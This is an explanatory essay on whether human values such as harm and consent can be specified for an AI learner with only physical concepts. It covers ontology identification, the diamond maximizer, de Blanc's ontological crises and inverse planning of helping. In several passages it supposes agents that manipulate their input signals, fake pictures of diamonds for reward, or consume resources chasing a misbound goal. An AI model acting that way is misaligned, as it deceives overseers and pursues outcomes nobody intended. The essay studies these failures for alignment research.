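# Specifying human values to a learner that has only physical concepts

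## The question and the terms needed to state it

Specifying human values for an artificial system means stating what people care about in a form the system can act on. People normally do this with words such as "harm", "consent" and "welfare". A hard case for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is a learner that has none of these concepts. Such a learner can represent where bodies are, how they move, and what pushes or causes what. Could anyone define harm or consent for it? Could it learn these concepts, or would someone have to add something to it first?

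A learner that has only physical concepts might record a scene this way. Two upright bodies, A and B, stand a metre apart in a room. A's hand closes around B's wrist and A moves backwards. B's feet slide across the floor for half a metre, then B's legs start to step, and both bodies pass through a doorway. B's shoulder strikes the frame on the way, and a patch of skin there turns dark over the next hour.

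A physical description of A pulling B out of a flat and bruising B's shoulder could fit a kidnapping or a neighbour rescuing B before the flat fills with smoke. The learner can represent the bruise, and because it has the concept of cause, it can work out that B would not have been bruised if A had not pulled. To tell whether A harmed B, it would also have to compare how things go for B with and without the pull, which requires some measure of things going well or badly. To tell whether B agreed to go, it would need B's wants and beliefs, and a way to distinguish walking along willingly from giving up. The description includes none of this, though all of it may depend on the positions and forces described.

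### Terms

In AI research, an ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a learner's model of the world can represent. A physical primitive is a basic concept in that set, such as position, motion, contact, force or cause, which the learner does not define from its other concepts. A value concept is one whose use involves evaluating something. Harm, consent, welfare and cruelty are obvious examples. Less obvious ones include "pest" and "contamination", whose definitions contain a judgement of good or bad, as one commenter observes in the discussion under *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post on how concepts map onto physical reality. A beetle, for example, is a pest only if someone minds its presence. The post itself criticises mathematical work on concepts for returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely considering friendship or goodness.

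A world model is the part of a learner that makes predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes its core function as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers disagree about much else, including whether a world model has to generate video, according to the survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025). In the notation of *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a, and the next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a). The learner never sees s directly. It receives an observation o with probability O(o | s) and has to infer the probable state from its observations. The learner's ontology is the vocabulary its world model uses to describe s.

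A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility. This is a crude model of human values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it, a conflict that a single ranking hides. U takes descriptions of outcomes as its input, so those descriptions must include whatever the preferences are about.

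### Four things that "building a concept from physics" can mean

The most demanding is explicit definition, a finite statement, in terms the learner already has, of exactly when a concept applies. Logicians test such statements by eliminability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains as the requirement that every sentence containing the new term have an equivalent sentence without it. "Collision" passes this test for the physical learner, because any sentence saying that two bodies collide can instead say that they come into contact while moving towards each other. The encyclopedia also grades how well definitions match existing usage, calling a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. The difference matters more for an AI system than for a dictionary, because a capable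 optimiser searches through possibilities that nobody has met yet and may bring about a case where the definition does not match the concept.

Writing the definition can also be a moral decision. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* uses the word "person" as an example. Anyone who redefines it in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities implicitly decides whether chimpanzees count as persons, perhaps without noticing.

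Supervenience requires much less. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's arrangement of colours, since that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. It is still a forgery, because being a forgery depends on who painted the canvas. Likewise, two versions of the doorway scene could match in every movement but differ in consent, if in only one of them B had asked the day before to be dragged out at a signal. Any physical base for consent must therefore include history and surroundings, and presumably B's brain.

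Almost everyone, including people who think that mind and body are separate substances, accepts that mental facts supervene on physical ones, meaning that the mental facts cannot differ unless the physical facts do. They disagree about how strong this "cannot" is. But supervenience doesn't give the learner a physical definition of value concepts that it can use. Even if supervenience holds as a matter of logic, it guarantees a physical condition for each value concept only if the conditions may be infinitely long. The condition for harm could be a list, joined by "or", of every complete physical state of the world in which someone is harmed. Nobody could write that list, and compiling it would require already knowing which states belong on it.

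People learn many concepts without a definition or a list, so a learner might learn the concept of harm from examples. Image classifiers learn "cat" from labelled photographs, though nobody can state the rule in terms of pixels. But any set of examples fits many concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's history, and Quine argues that nothing in the speaker's behaviour settles which. They also mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" based on the snow behind the wolves. Value concepts pose a further difficulty because their instances may look nothing alike. Sotala quotes psychologists who say that the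 death of a parent and the birth of a child can both produce sadness if a person sees each as the loss of something valued.

A programmer can specify harm by pointing to people who already have the concept. The programmer tells the learner to treat as harm whatever those people would call harm, and the learner asks them or predicts their answers. Ostensive definition is a modest version of this in ordinary language. Someone looks at a branch and names the insect on it Charlie, and speakers now have a name for something they may have had no way to pick out with their older vocabulary. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, sketches a much more elaborate version for AI. A person evaluates only what happens over the next day and chooses whom to trust with later judgements, by default a near-future self. That delegate chooses another, and after many rounds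 the chain reaches someone wise enough to evaluate the far future. Pointing to people works only if the learner can find them. *Ontology identification* illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose goal describes its programmers as made of carbon atoms, but whose later physics contains only quantum fields.

Succeeding at one of these tasks usually does not mean succeeding at the others, except that a physical definition with no possible counterexamples guarantees supervenience. A good cipher can be defined in a few pages, but a learner that sees only its inputs and outputs has no practical way to recover that definition. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not define it. A patient who relies on a dermatologist's verdict on a mole has pointed at the concept of malignancy without having learned it. Supervenience alone does not provide a definition, a method of learning, or anyone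 to point at.

### Why alignment depends on the answer

A designer can state a goal for a system only in terms that the system can represent or be taught to represent. Rane and colleagues give the example of young children who lack the adult concept of volume. These children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same quantity into each. If an adult asks such a child to share juice fairly between glasses of different shapes, the child will divide it unevenly, even when trying to do as asked.

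De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the machine version of the problem. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics, and its goal is to keep some region at a certain temperature. The designer defined that goal by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the new model at all, so the utility function loses its input.

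De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from the old ontology into the new one. Let U assign numbers to the states of the old ontology, and let φ map each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Applying φ and then U gives every new state a number. De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a four-cell corridor and then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search looked for the φ that best preserved the effects of each action and what the agent would see. It matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent kept its goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is intractable for large ontologies. The test was also easy because both corridors had a right-hand end, whereas a model made only of bodies and forces has no obvious counterpart to "B agreed".

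A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the physics turns out to be. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an input signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes instead that the designer write specifications and the agent match them to objects in whatever model it learns. This helps if the learned model contains suitable objects.

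*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the same difficulty, argues that human values take latent variables as their input, not sense data or molecules as such. Latent variables are things a person infers rather than senses directly, such as trees, cars and other people. For example, people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, since someone can smile without being happy. Some of these variables may not even exist, since a person can value the happiness of ghosts. The essay concludes that an AI meant to learn values from people, without being given definitions, would still need some notion of what those variables are. Without one, it would be like a program learning to imitate grep, a text-search tool, with no access to text.

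*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a small version of this failure in simulation. A simulated walker moved through grid mazes whose blocks contained passable notches, but it treated every block as solid. The walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one. In two of the three mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through a notch, so the walker went to the yellow goal instead. A standard program for inferring preferences from behaviour, which assumed that the walker understood the maze, concluded with confidence that it preferred yellow. A program that inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

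Today's language models train on text full of value words, so they are not learners with only physical concepts. Such a learner is still useful to think about, because anything else it needs must come from a source we can identify.

### Three starting points

"Only physical concepts" is itself ambiguous, and arguments that work for one reading can fail for another.

Raw sensory data is the output of a camera or microphone. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that raw pixels carry no explicit representation of permanence or causality, so a learner that starts from them does not yet have even the physical primitives. This data does not determine the facts about value either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists ways a camera could keep recording healthy-looking people after something has gone badly wrong, including a lens aimed at a moving picture and automata built to look human.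 The puzzle of how genes could attach wants to concepts a brain has not yet learned also concerns a learner that starts from sensory signals. Research on text-trained models, including the order in which they acquire physical and moral concepts, deals with learners that start from strings of characters instead. The dispute over these models is partly about symbol grounding, which is whatever connects a word to the things it stands for beyond its relations to other words.

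Everyday intuitive physics describes solid objects that persist, block one another, push and fall. The doorway scene is described in these terms, as are experiments in which moving shapes seem to help or hinder each other, causal definitions of harm, and the question of why the same movement can be an examination or an assault. Infant researchers also work at this level when they propose that babies have core knowledge, a handful of early specialised systems for representing things such as objects and agents. The debate over how children learn number words starts from the same systems. Whether facts about value supervene at this level depends on how much the description includes. A description of limbs and surfaces that omits what is happening inside B's head can be identical whether B is willing or terrified.

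Fundamental physics describes the world in terms of particles or quantum fields. At this level, supervenience is most plausible but familiar objects are hardest to find. *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines an AI that describes a room as constantly changing fields, and a person who asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The report argues that the AI should answer yes, since in the person's model the chair still looks the same because it is the same chair. Philosophical arguments about whether cruelty follows any physical pattern cover all non-evaluative descriptions, so they apply to both fundamental and everyday physics. The goal of making as much diamond as possible is stated in terms of atoms, treated as if they were fundamental, and involves no value concepts.

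## Diamond: defining a goal in terms of atoms

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Yudkowsky offered it as a test problem because specifying this goal doesn't require anyone to define harm or consent. If designers cannot tie even this goal to a machine's model of the world, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle. The thought experiment also gives the machine unlimited computing power, to set aside practical limits.

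Yudkowsky's definition of the goal looks precise. A carbon atom counts as diamond for as long as covalent bonds (shared electrons) join it to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state, with each atom's time measured by a clock that travels with it.

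Even this definition does not quite match the ordinary concept of diamond, because it also counts the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas, which has four carbon neighbours. This hardly matters, because only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, so the machine would score far better by making solid diamond. A smaller error in the definition could matter much more. A reader's comment under the article quotes a version that required three neighbours instead of four, which would have led the machine to try to fill the universe with graphite.

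### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Ontology identification means finding the things a learner's goal was meant to be about in the learner's own model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes two difficulties in doing this.

The problem of unknown substrate arises because we don't know what the world is ultimately made of. The definition of diamond mentions protons, which consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something else. Physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so a designer who defines the goal in terms of today's physics is assuming that they won't find a deeper layer.

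The problem of unknown representation is that a programmer may know exactly what diamond is and still not know which numbers in the machine's memory stand for it. The tutorial *ontology identification* considers showing the machine a diamond, some graphite and some carbon nanotubes through its webcam and noting which parts of its model respond. But what the programmer learns this way goes out of date as soon as the machine reorganises its model to run more efficiently, which Arbital expects to happen long before the machine discovers any new physics. A realistic machine would also describe the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and nobody had a formal account of how to reason across them.

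AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an extreme case. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its future observations, and it gives more weight to shorter programs. The programmers know that each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's signal, but they have no general rule for interpreting anything inside the program. The best predictor might simulate a universe whose inhabitants predict webcam signals, in which case any count of our diamonds would be in the inhabitants' thoughts. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only encourage it to fake them.

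### An agent that can conceive only of classical atoms

One way to remove the problem of unknown representation is to restrict the agent to models that its programmers can read. Arbital describes programmers who know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, and each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. Arbital also assumes that the simulations reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far, and that the agent can work out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

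Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. AIXI-atomic cannot do this because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus.

The agent has to explain the results with classical atoms instead. It could add a special rule for each odd result, but every rule makes the hypothesis longer, and new experiments keep requiring more rules. Classical atoms can also form a computer that simulates quantum physics. Describing this computer makes the hypothesis longer by a large but fixed amount. Once the special rules would be longer than that description, the agent's best hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to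 the webcam.

Under this hypothesis, everything we would call the world is a pattern in the computer's memory. The diamond in a ring is data containing no type-6 atoms, so it scores nothing. Only diamond in the supposed universe outside the computer counts, and AIXI-atomic chooses its actions to affect that universe. Arbital does not predict how it would then behave.

Letting the agent also consider quantum universes would not fix this if its utility function still returned zero for any universe without classical atoms. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(h) × U(h, a) over all hypotheses h. If the quantum hypotheses have 99.9999% of the probability, they still add zero to every action's total, so the hypotheses with the remaining 0.0001% determine every choice. The agent therefore acts just like one that considers quantum physics impossible. Even though that remaining probability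 is small, the agent could still use up everything within reach for a slightly better chance of diamond somewhere else, because it chooses by comparing actions with one another.

### De Blanc's method, worked through

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's translation method is a candidate formula for utility rebinding, which means redefining the goal in the new ontology, for agents whose models have a finite number of states, although Arbital states that no candidate is known.

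In such a model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Besides the map φ from new states to old ones, de Blanc looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. The best pair minimises

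Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if something happens that the prediction had ruled out. To compute the first term, take a new state, translate it into old states, use the old model to predict the effect of action x, and translate the answer back. Then compare it with the new model's own prediction. The second term makes the same kind of comparison for what the agent would see, and the last two terms run the test in the opposite direction. (The printed formula has an extra map at the front of each observation term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. The form above follows de Blanc's explanation.)

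In the example of the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four, the agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this translation:

| New cell | Old cell | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
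| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities. The observation terms determine which old cells the two new ends correspond to, since translating the new right end into anything but the old right end would predict the wrong view. The three middle cells all look the same, so only the effects of moving left and right distinguish them.

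A graded goal shows the averaging more clearly. If the four old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. One objection to translating a goal is that the result keeps the coarse steps of the old model. For example, a thermostat whose model had only whole degrees and whose goal was warmth might still rate 20.1 and 20.9 degrees as equally good after an upgrade. A probabilistic map can smooth such steps, as it does for the middle cell, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

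A bigger weakness is that the formula depends only on what the agent can see and do. Suppose two old states produce the same observations and respond identically to every action, but one contains a diamond and the other a perfect fake. The formula can't distinguish them, though the goal depends on the difference. The corridor is also an easy example, as is common. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes the usual examples of such crises because the right answer is fairly obvious.

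### Is there a crisis at all?

An agent with a fixed ontology, such as AIXI-atomic, never has an ontological crisis. It either finds the world more and more confusing or explains its observations in the old terms, and its utility function stays well defined throughout. But a well-defined goal can still be the wrong one. According to the wiki entry *Ontological crisis*, an agent that can no longer understand the world is no threat, and the worst outcome is an agent that keeps acting on its old goals.

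One can also assume the problem away, as *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) does. It models an agent that meets evidence none of its causal models can explain, and gives the agent a rule for which models to adopt next. Utility is a variable in every model, so it keeps its meaning when the agent adopts new ones. In one example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras and then finds that people are breeding them. The governor may learn about breeders but never has to work out what "fewer cobras" means.

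In two comments under Arbital's article, a commenter raises a more damaging objection, that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which everyone agrees would fail for real goals. A designer would more likely have the agent learn a concept such as "programmer" from its observations, and the same learning process could then find programmers again under a new physics. The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, and today's AI systems do learn their concepts. It leaves open whether a learned concept will carry over to new situations in the way its teachers intended. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

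### Translating between learned models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have asked when a concept in one learned model has a counterpart in another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. Each agent's latents must fully explain how the two parts are related. The first agent wants a guarantee that its latent can be computed from the second agent's latents, whatever those are.

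The guarantee holds if and only if the latent meets two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. It satisfies mediation because, once someone knows the temperature, the details of one region of the gas reveal almost nothing more about a distant region. It satisfies redundancy because either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

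The proof has two parts. The second agent's latents must explain the relationship between the two regions, so they must contain any information that both regions carry, including the temperature. The second agent could also go as far as using the full state of one region as its latent, so a concept that is guaranteed to translate must be readable from that region alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be readable from the other region alone.

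The crystal structure of a stone plausibly comes close to meeting both conditions, since any fragment reveals it and distant fragments share little else. If so, AIXI-atomic's model would contain diamond after all, in the memory of its imaginary computer, but the utility function would be applied to the wrong part of the model. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one, and nobody has shown that consent or welfare is one. The forum post *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* discusses a related version based on structure shared by several strings of data instead of several random variables.

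*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. Let λ̂(ξ) be the list of features that one ontology assigns to a possible course of events ξ, and let λ(ξ) be the list that another ontology assigns. A linear translation Ψ must satisfy Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ, so each feature in the second list is a weighted sum of features in the first. No such translation exists if two courses of events have the same features in the first ontology but different features in the second.

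Experiments suggest that translations between trained networks can be simple. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared language and vision models. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. They used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one model's directions to another's, then tested it on others. Between language models, the rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. They also took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that answers questions about images. When they added the result to the second model's representation of a photo of a dog, that model answered "elephant".

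Some of this agreement could come from training on paired images and captions, so Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained without text. A single rotation still mapped object classes that they had left out of the fitting between classifiers, in both directions. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of unknown representation, because knowing where some concepts are in a model helped to find others. However, the test concepts were everyday objects, and people had chosen the classifiers' categories.

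Studies of models of physical environments have found similar results. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents separately on different views of one environment and found that a nearly distance-preserving linear map connected the agents' models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) transferred internal features between world models with limited loss of performance. AI models of atoms and materials, which are closest to the diamond case, also share a common representation, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*.

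A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that models trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data come from one world and the training pairs link the same states of that world. None of this work applies to AIXI-atomic, because its programmers fixed its representation in advance and it could not learn a better one.

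### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even a perfect translation would leave some cases undecided. Arbital suggests finding carbon in an unfamiliar model by its structure, as a thing made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs that shares Xs with four similar things. If X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, this description matches carbon-12 but not carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about one in ninety carbon atoms, or the much rarer carbon-14, which has eight.

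The old goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the programmers of 1900 had never heard of neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen, so a diamond made of it would gradually stop being diamond. A jeweller and a chemist might reasonably disagree about whether this matters. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons, but that is a decision about what to value, and only someone who knew about neutrons could have written it down.

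The choice seems trivial for diamonds but not for persons, as Arbital's comparison with chimpanzees shows. Suppose scientists know all the relevant facts about chimpanzees, including that they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans, plan, show empathy, and lack recursive language (the ability to embed phrases within phrases without limit). People who used to value whole human minds would still have to decide how much they value a mind with only some of the parts.

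Arbital suggests separating the mechanical part of the problem from the part that involves values. A machine might take "carbon" to include carbon-12, which nobody would dispute, and ask its programmers whether the other isotopes count too. To do that, it has to recognise which cases are doubtful.

### Does extending a concept require human values?

One hope behind *Eliciting latent knowledge* was that an AI could leave such judgements to people. It would answer factual questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond will still be in its vault afterwards, and people would use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. The alignment researchers Robert Miles and Alex Flint doubt that facts and values can be fully separated in this way. They claim that factual questions and answers alone cannot teach a machine how to extend human concepts to very unfamiliar situations, because people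 extend their concepts in whatever way suits their goals.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* turns the claim into a partly formal argument. It considers a method that learns from people's answers in easy cases and produces a system that never answers yes when the truth is no, but does answer yes in at least one case outside the easy ones. Those new cases are added to the training data, and the method is run again. Errors don't build up, because false yeses never enter the data. If each round can find something new to learn from, the process stops only when the system answers every case correctly. Some of those cases would force people to revise the concept of diamond, and the system would have predicted their revisions from data that contain nothing about their goals.

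This is not a proof of impossibility, since the write-up reports no formal contradiction and does not show that the process would ever reach its end point. Critics also found a gap in the argument. It begins with questions that have clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, but its surprising conclusion concerns situations where "diamond" or "vault" no longer has a clear meaning. If such situations were excluded at the start, the process could stop before reaching them. If they were included, assuming that the method works on them already assumes the surprising part.

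The machine could also answer "unclear". A planner that accepts only a definite yes would avoid turning the diamond to dust, even if no one had settled whether diamond dust counts. Flint replies that knowing when to answer "unclear" also requires knowledge of values. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would make no difference to anyone. Moving or rotating either one is harmless. Geometry alone does not explain why mirroring is acceptable for the diamond but fatal for the dog.

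A cautious machine could refuse to answer in both cases because its training included no mirrored objects. Refusing would be a mistake in the diamond's case, but a minor one. However, a machine that refused whenever a situation was new would be useless, since every future situation is new in some respect, and deciding which respects matter requires values. People learn one another's concepts from a few examples, as a commenter on the write-up observes, but they start with similar brains and similar wants. Miles and Flint therefore have a good case for a weaker claim than the one they make: a machine that knows nothing of human values can extend human concepts safely, but only by refusing to answer in many cases where a person would see no difficulty.

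## Helping and hindering: inferring goals from moving shapes

Yudkowsky could define diamond without mentioning anyone's goals, but whether one person's movements help another depends on what the other person is trying to do. Yet people readily see helping, chasing and fighting in films that contain only moving shapes.

The classic example is a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel showed to undergraduate women in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers simply to write down what happened, and 33 of them described living beings, usually people. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the smaller man while the larger one smashes up the house in a rage. The other viewer described the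 film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" at one point.

A second group of 36, who were told to treat the shapes as people, agreed closely about the details. Nearly all (97%) used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 92% said the disc went into the house for safety or to get away from the fight. When another 44 women watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One described a prisoner and an executioner, and another described a couple arguing over a child.

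Some of these impressions follow from simple physical cues. If the large triangle touches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large one hit the small one. In the reversed film, the small triangle seems to hit the large one. Other impressions depend on more of the film. When a triangle and the door move together, their movement doesn't show which is pushing, but viewers always said it was the triangle. Heider and Simmel explain this by the fact that the door never moves by itself in the film. Similarly, when two shapes move in single file, the one behind may be chasing or the one in front may be leading. Heider and Simmel conclude that viewers cannot infer motives from the movements alone. A disc that enters a house could be hiding, looking for something or walking into a trap.

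### Running a plan backwards

Inverse planning is a candidate for the missing computation. An observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its movements by assuming that it acts roughly efficiently. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, worked this out for goals in simple mazes. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For each goal, it calculates how likely a fairly efficient agent would be to take the observed path. It then combines the two with Bayes' rule:

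P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer finishes by scaling the results to add up to 1.

The assumption that the agent moves efficiently determines the probability of the path. Every step has a cost, and the agent chooses a step with probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the cost of that step plus the cost of the shortest route from there to the goal. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the best route, and one with a β of zero moves at random.

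In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Goal A is in the top right corner and goal B is in the bottom right. A wall fills the lower two squares of the middle column, so the agent can only cross through the top row. Each move takes the agent one square up, down, left or right and has a cost of 1. β is 1, and the observer initially considers A and B equally likely.

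The agent moves up. With a solid wall this was its only move, so the observer learns nothing and both goals stay at 50%. If the wall instead has a gap in its bottom square, B is two steps away through the gap, and going up first makes the trip four steps long. An agent heading for B would therefore go up with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.12. An agent heading for A could take either of two four-step routes, so it would go up with probability 0.5. Seeing the agent move up therefore raises the probability of A to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or about 81%.

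| | Probability of A, solid wall | Probability of A, wall with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one step up | 50% | 81% |
| After two steps up | 50% | 97% |

The agent's movements are identical in both columns. The observer learns more from them when there is a gap because the agent has passed up a shortcut to B.

People make the same kind of inference. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 adults watched a dot move through a larger maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the film paused. They rated a goal lower if the dot could have reached it through a gap in a wall but went around the wall instead. The average ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the goal never changed, and at 0.97 with one in which it could occasionally change.

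These figures need careful interpretation, because a crude rule that considered only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. Most of the clips were easy enough for any method. The rule failed when the latest moves suited two goals equally but an earlier detour favoured one of them. Viewers rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule rated the two about equally.

In another experiment, 23 adults watched an agent travel to its goal, sometimes with a repeated detour, and judged which way it would go from a new starting point. The model with changing goals now correlated at only 0.54 with their judgements, while a model that allowed for one stop on the way correlated at 0.96. Inverse planning thus depends heavily on which kinds of goal the observer can consider, and the researchers had supplied those kinds here.

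### Helping as a preference about someone else's success

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended the method to goals that concern another agent. Their 2009 model gives each agent a reward function, which is a utility function that assigns a number to each moment instead of to a final outcome. If agent j has a social goal towards agent i, its reward is

Rⱼ = ρ × E[Rᵢ] − c,

where E[Rᵢ] is the reward that j expects i to get, and c is the cost of j's own action. The agent j is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if ρ is negative. The size of ρ measures how much j cares about i's success compared with its own effort.

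For example, suppose moving a boulder out of i's way carries a penalty of 1 for j and raises i's expected reward by 0.5, while standing still carries a penalty of 0.1 and doesn't change i's expected reward. If ρ is 3, moving the boulder is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 to j, and standing still is worth −0.1, so j moves it. If ρ is 1, moving it is worth −0.5, so j stands still even though it would prefer i to succeed. If ρ is −3 and the path is clear, j would accept a penalty of 1 to push the boulder into i's way.

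Shoving someone towards a goal, clearing the path and stepping aside can all count as helping, although they look nothing alike, because the definition doesn't mention boulders or specify any movement, such as pushing. The definition requires j to predict what i will do, so a helper needs a model of how i plans. An observer can work out both agents' goals together, without being told what i wants.

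Ullman and colleagues tested the model with 24 short films of a large agent and a small one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Half the films also had a boulder. The large agent could push the boulder or the small agent, whose own moves failed about 40% of the time. Twenty adults saw each film in full and cut off at three different points, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they chose whether the large agent was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it.

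The researchers compared inverse planning with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. They fitted this model directly to the viewers' average answers, which should have given it an advantage.

| Correlation with human judgements | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
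| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model was good at identifying goals that involved objects, since an agent that wants a flower tends to approach it. It was much worse at distinguishing helpers from hinderers, because both stay near the small agent. When the researchers fitted it only to films without a boulder, its correlation on films with one fell to 0.42. Inverse planning chose the same goal as most viewers in 23 of the 24 full films. This result is a little less impressive because the researchers had chosen ranges for some of its settings that suited the films.

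This reward function captures effective help better than the wish to help. In one film, the small agent is already next to the room with the flower when the large agent comes up from behind, pushes it one step closer and leaves. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping, but in the model it was not, because the small agent would probably have reached the flower anyway and the push took effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help someone pursue a goal even when they expect the attempt to fail, which an agent with this reward function would not do.

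### What this adds to physics

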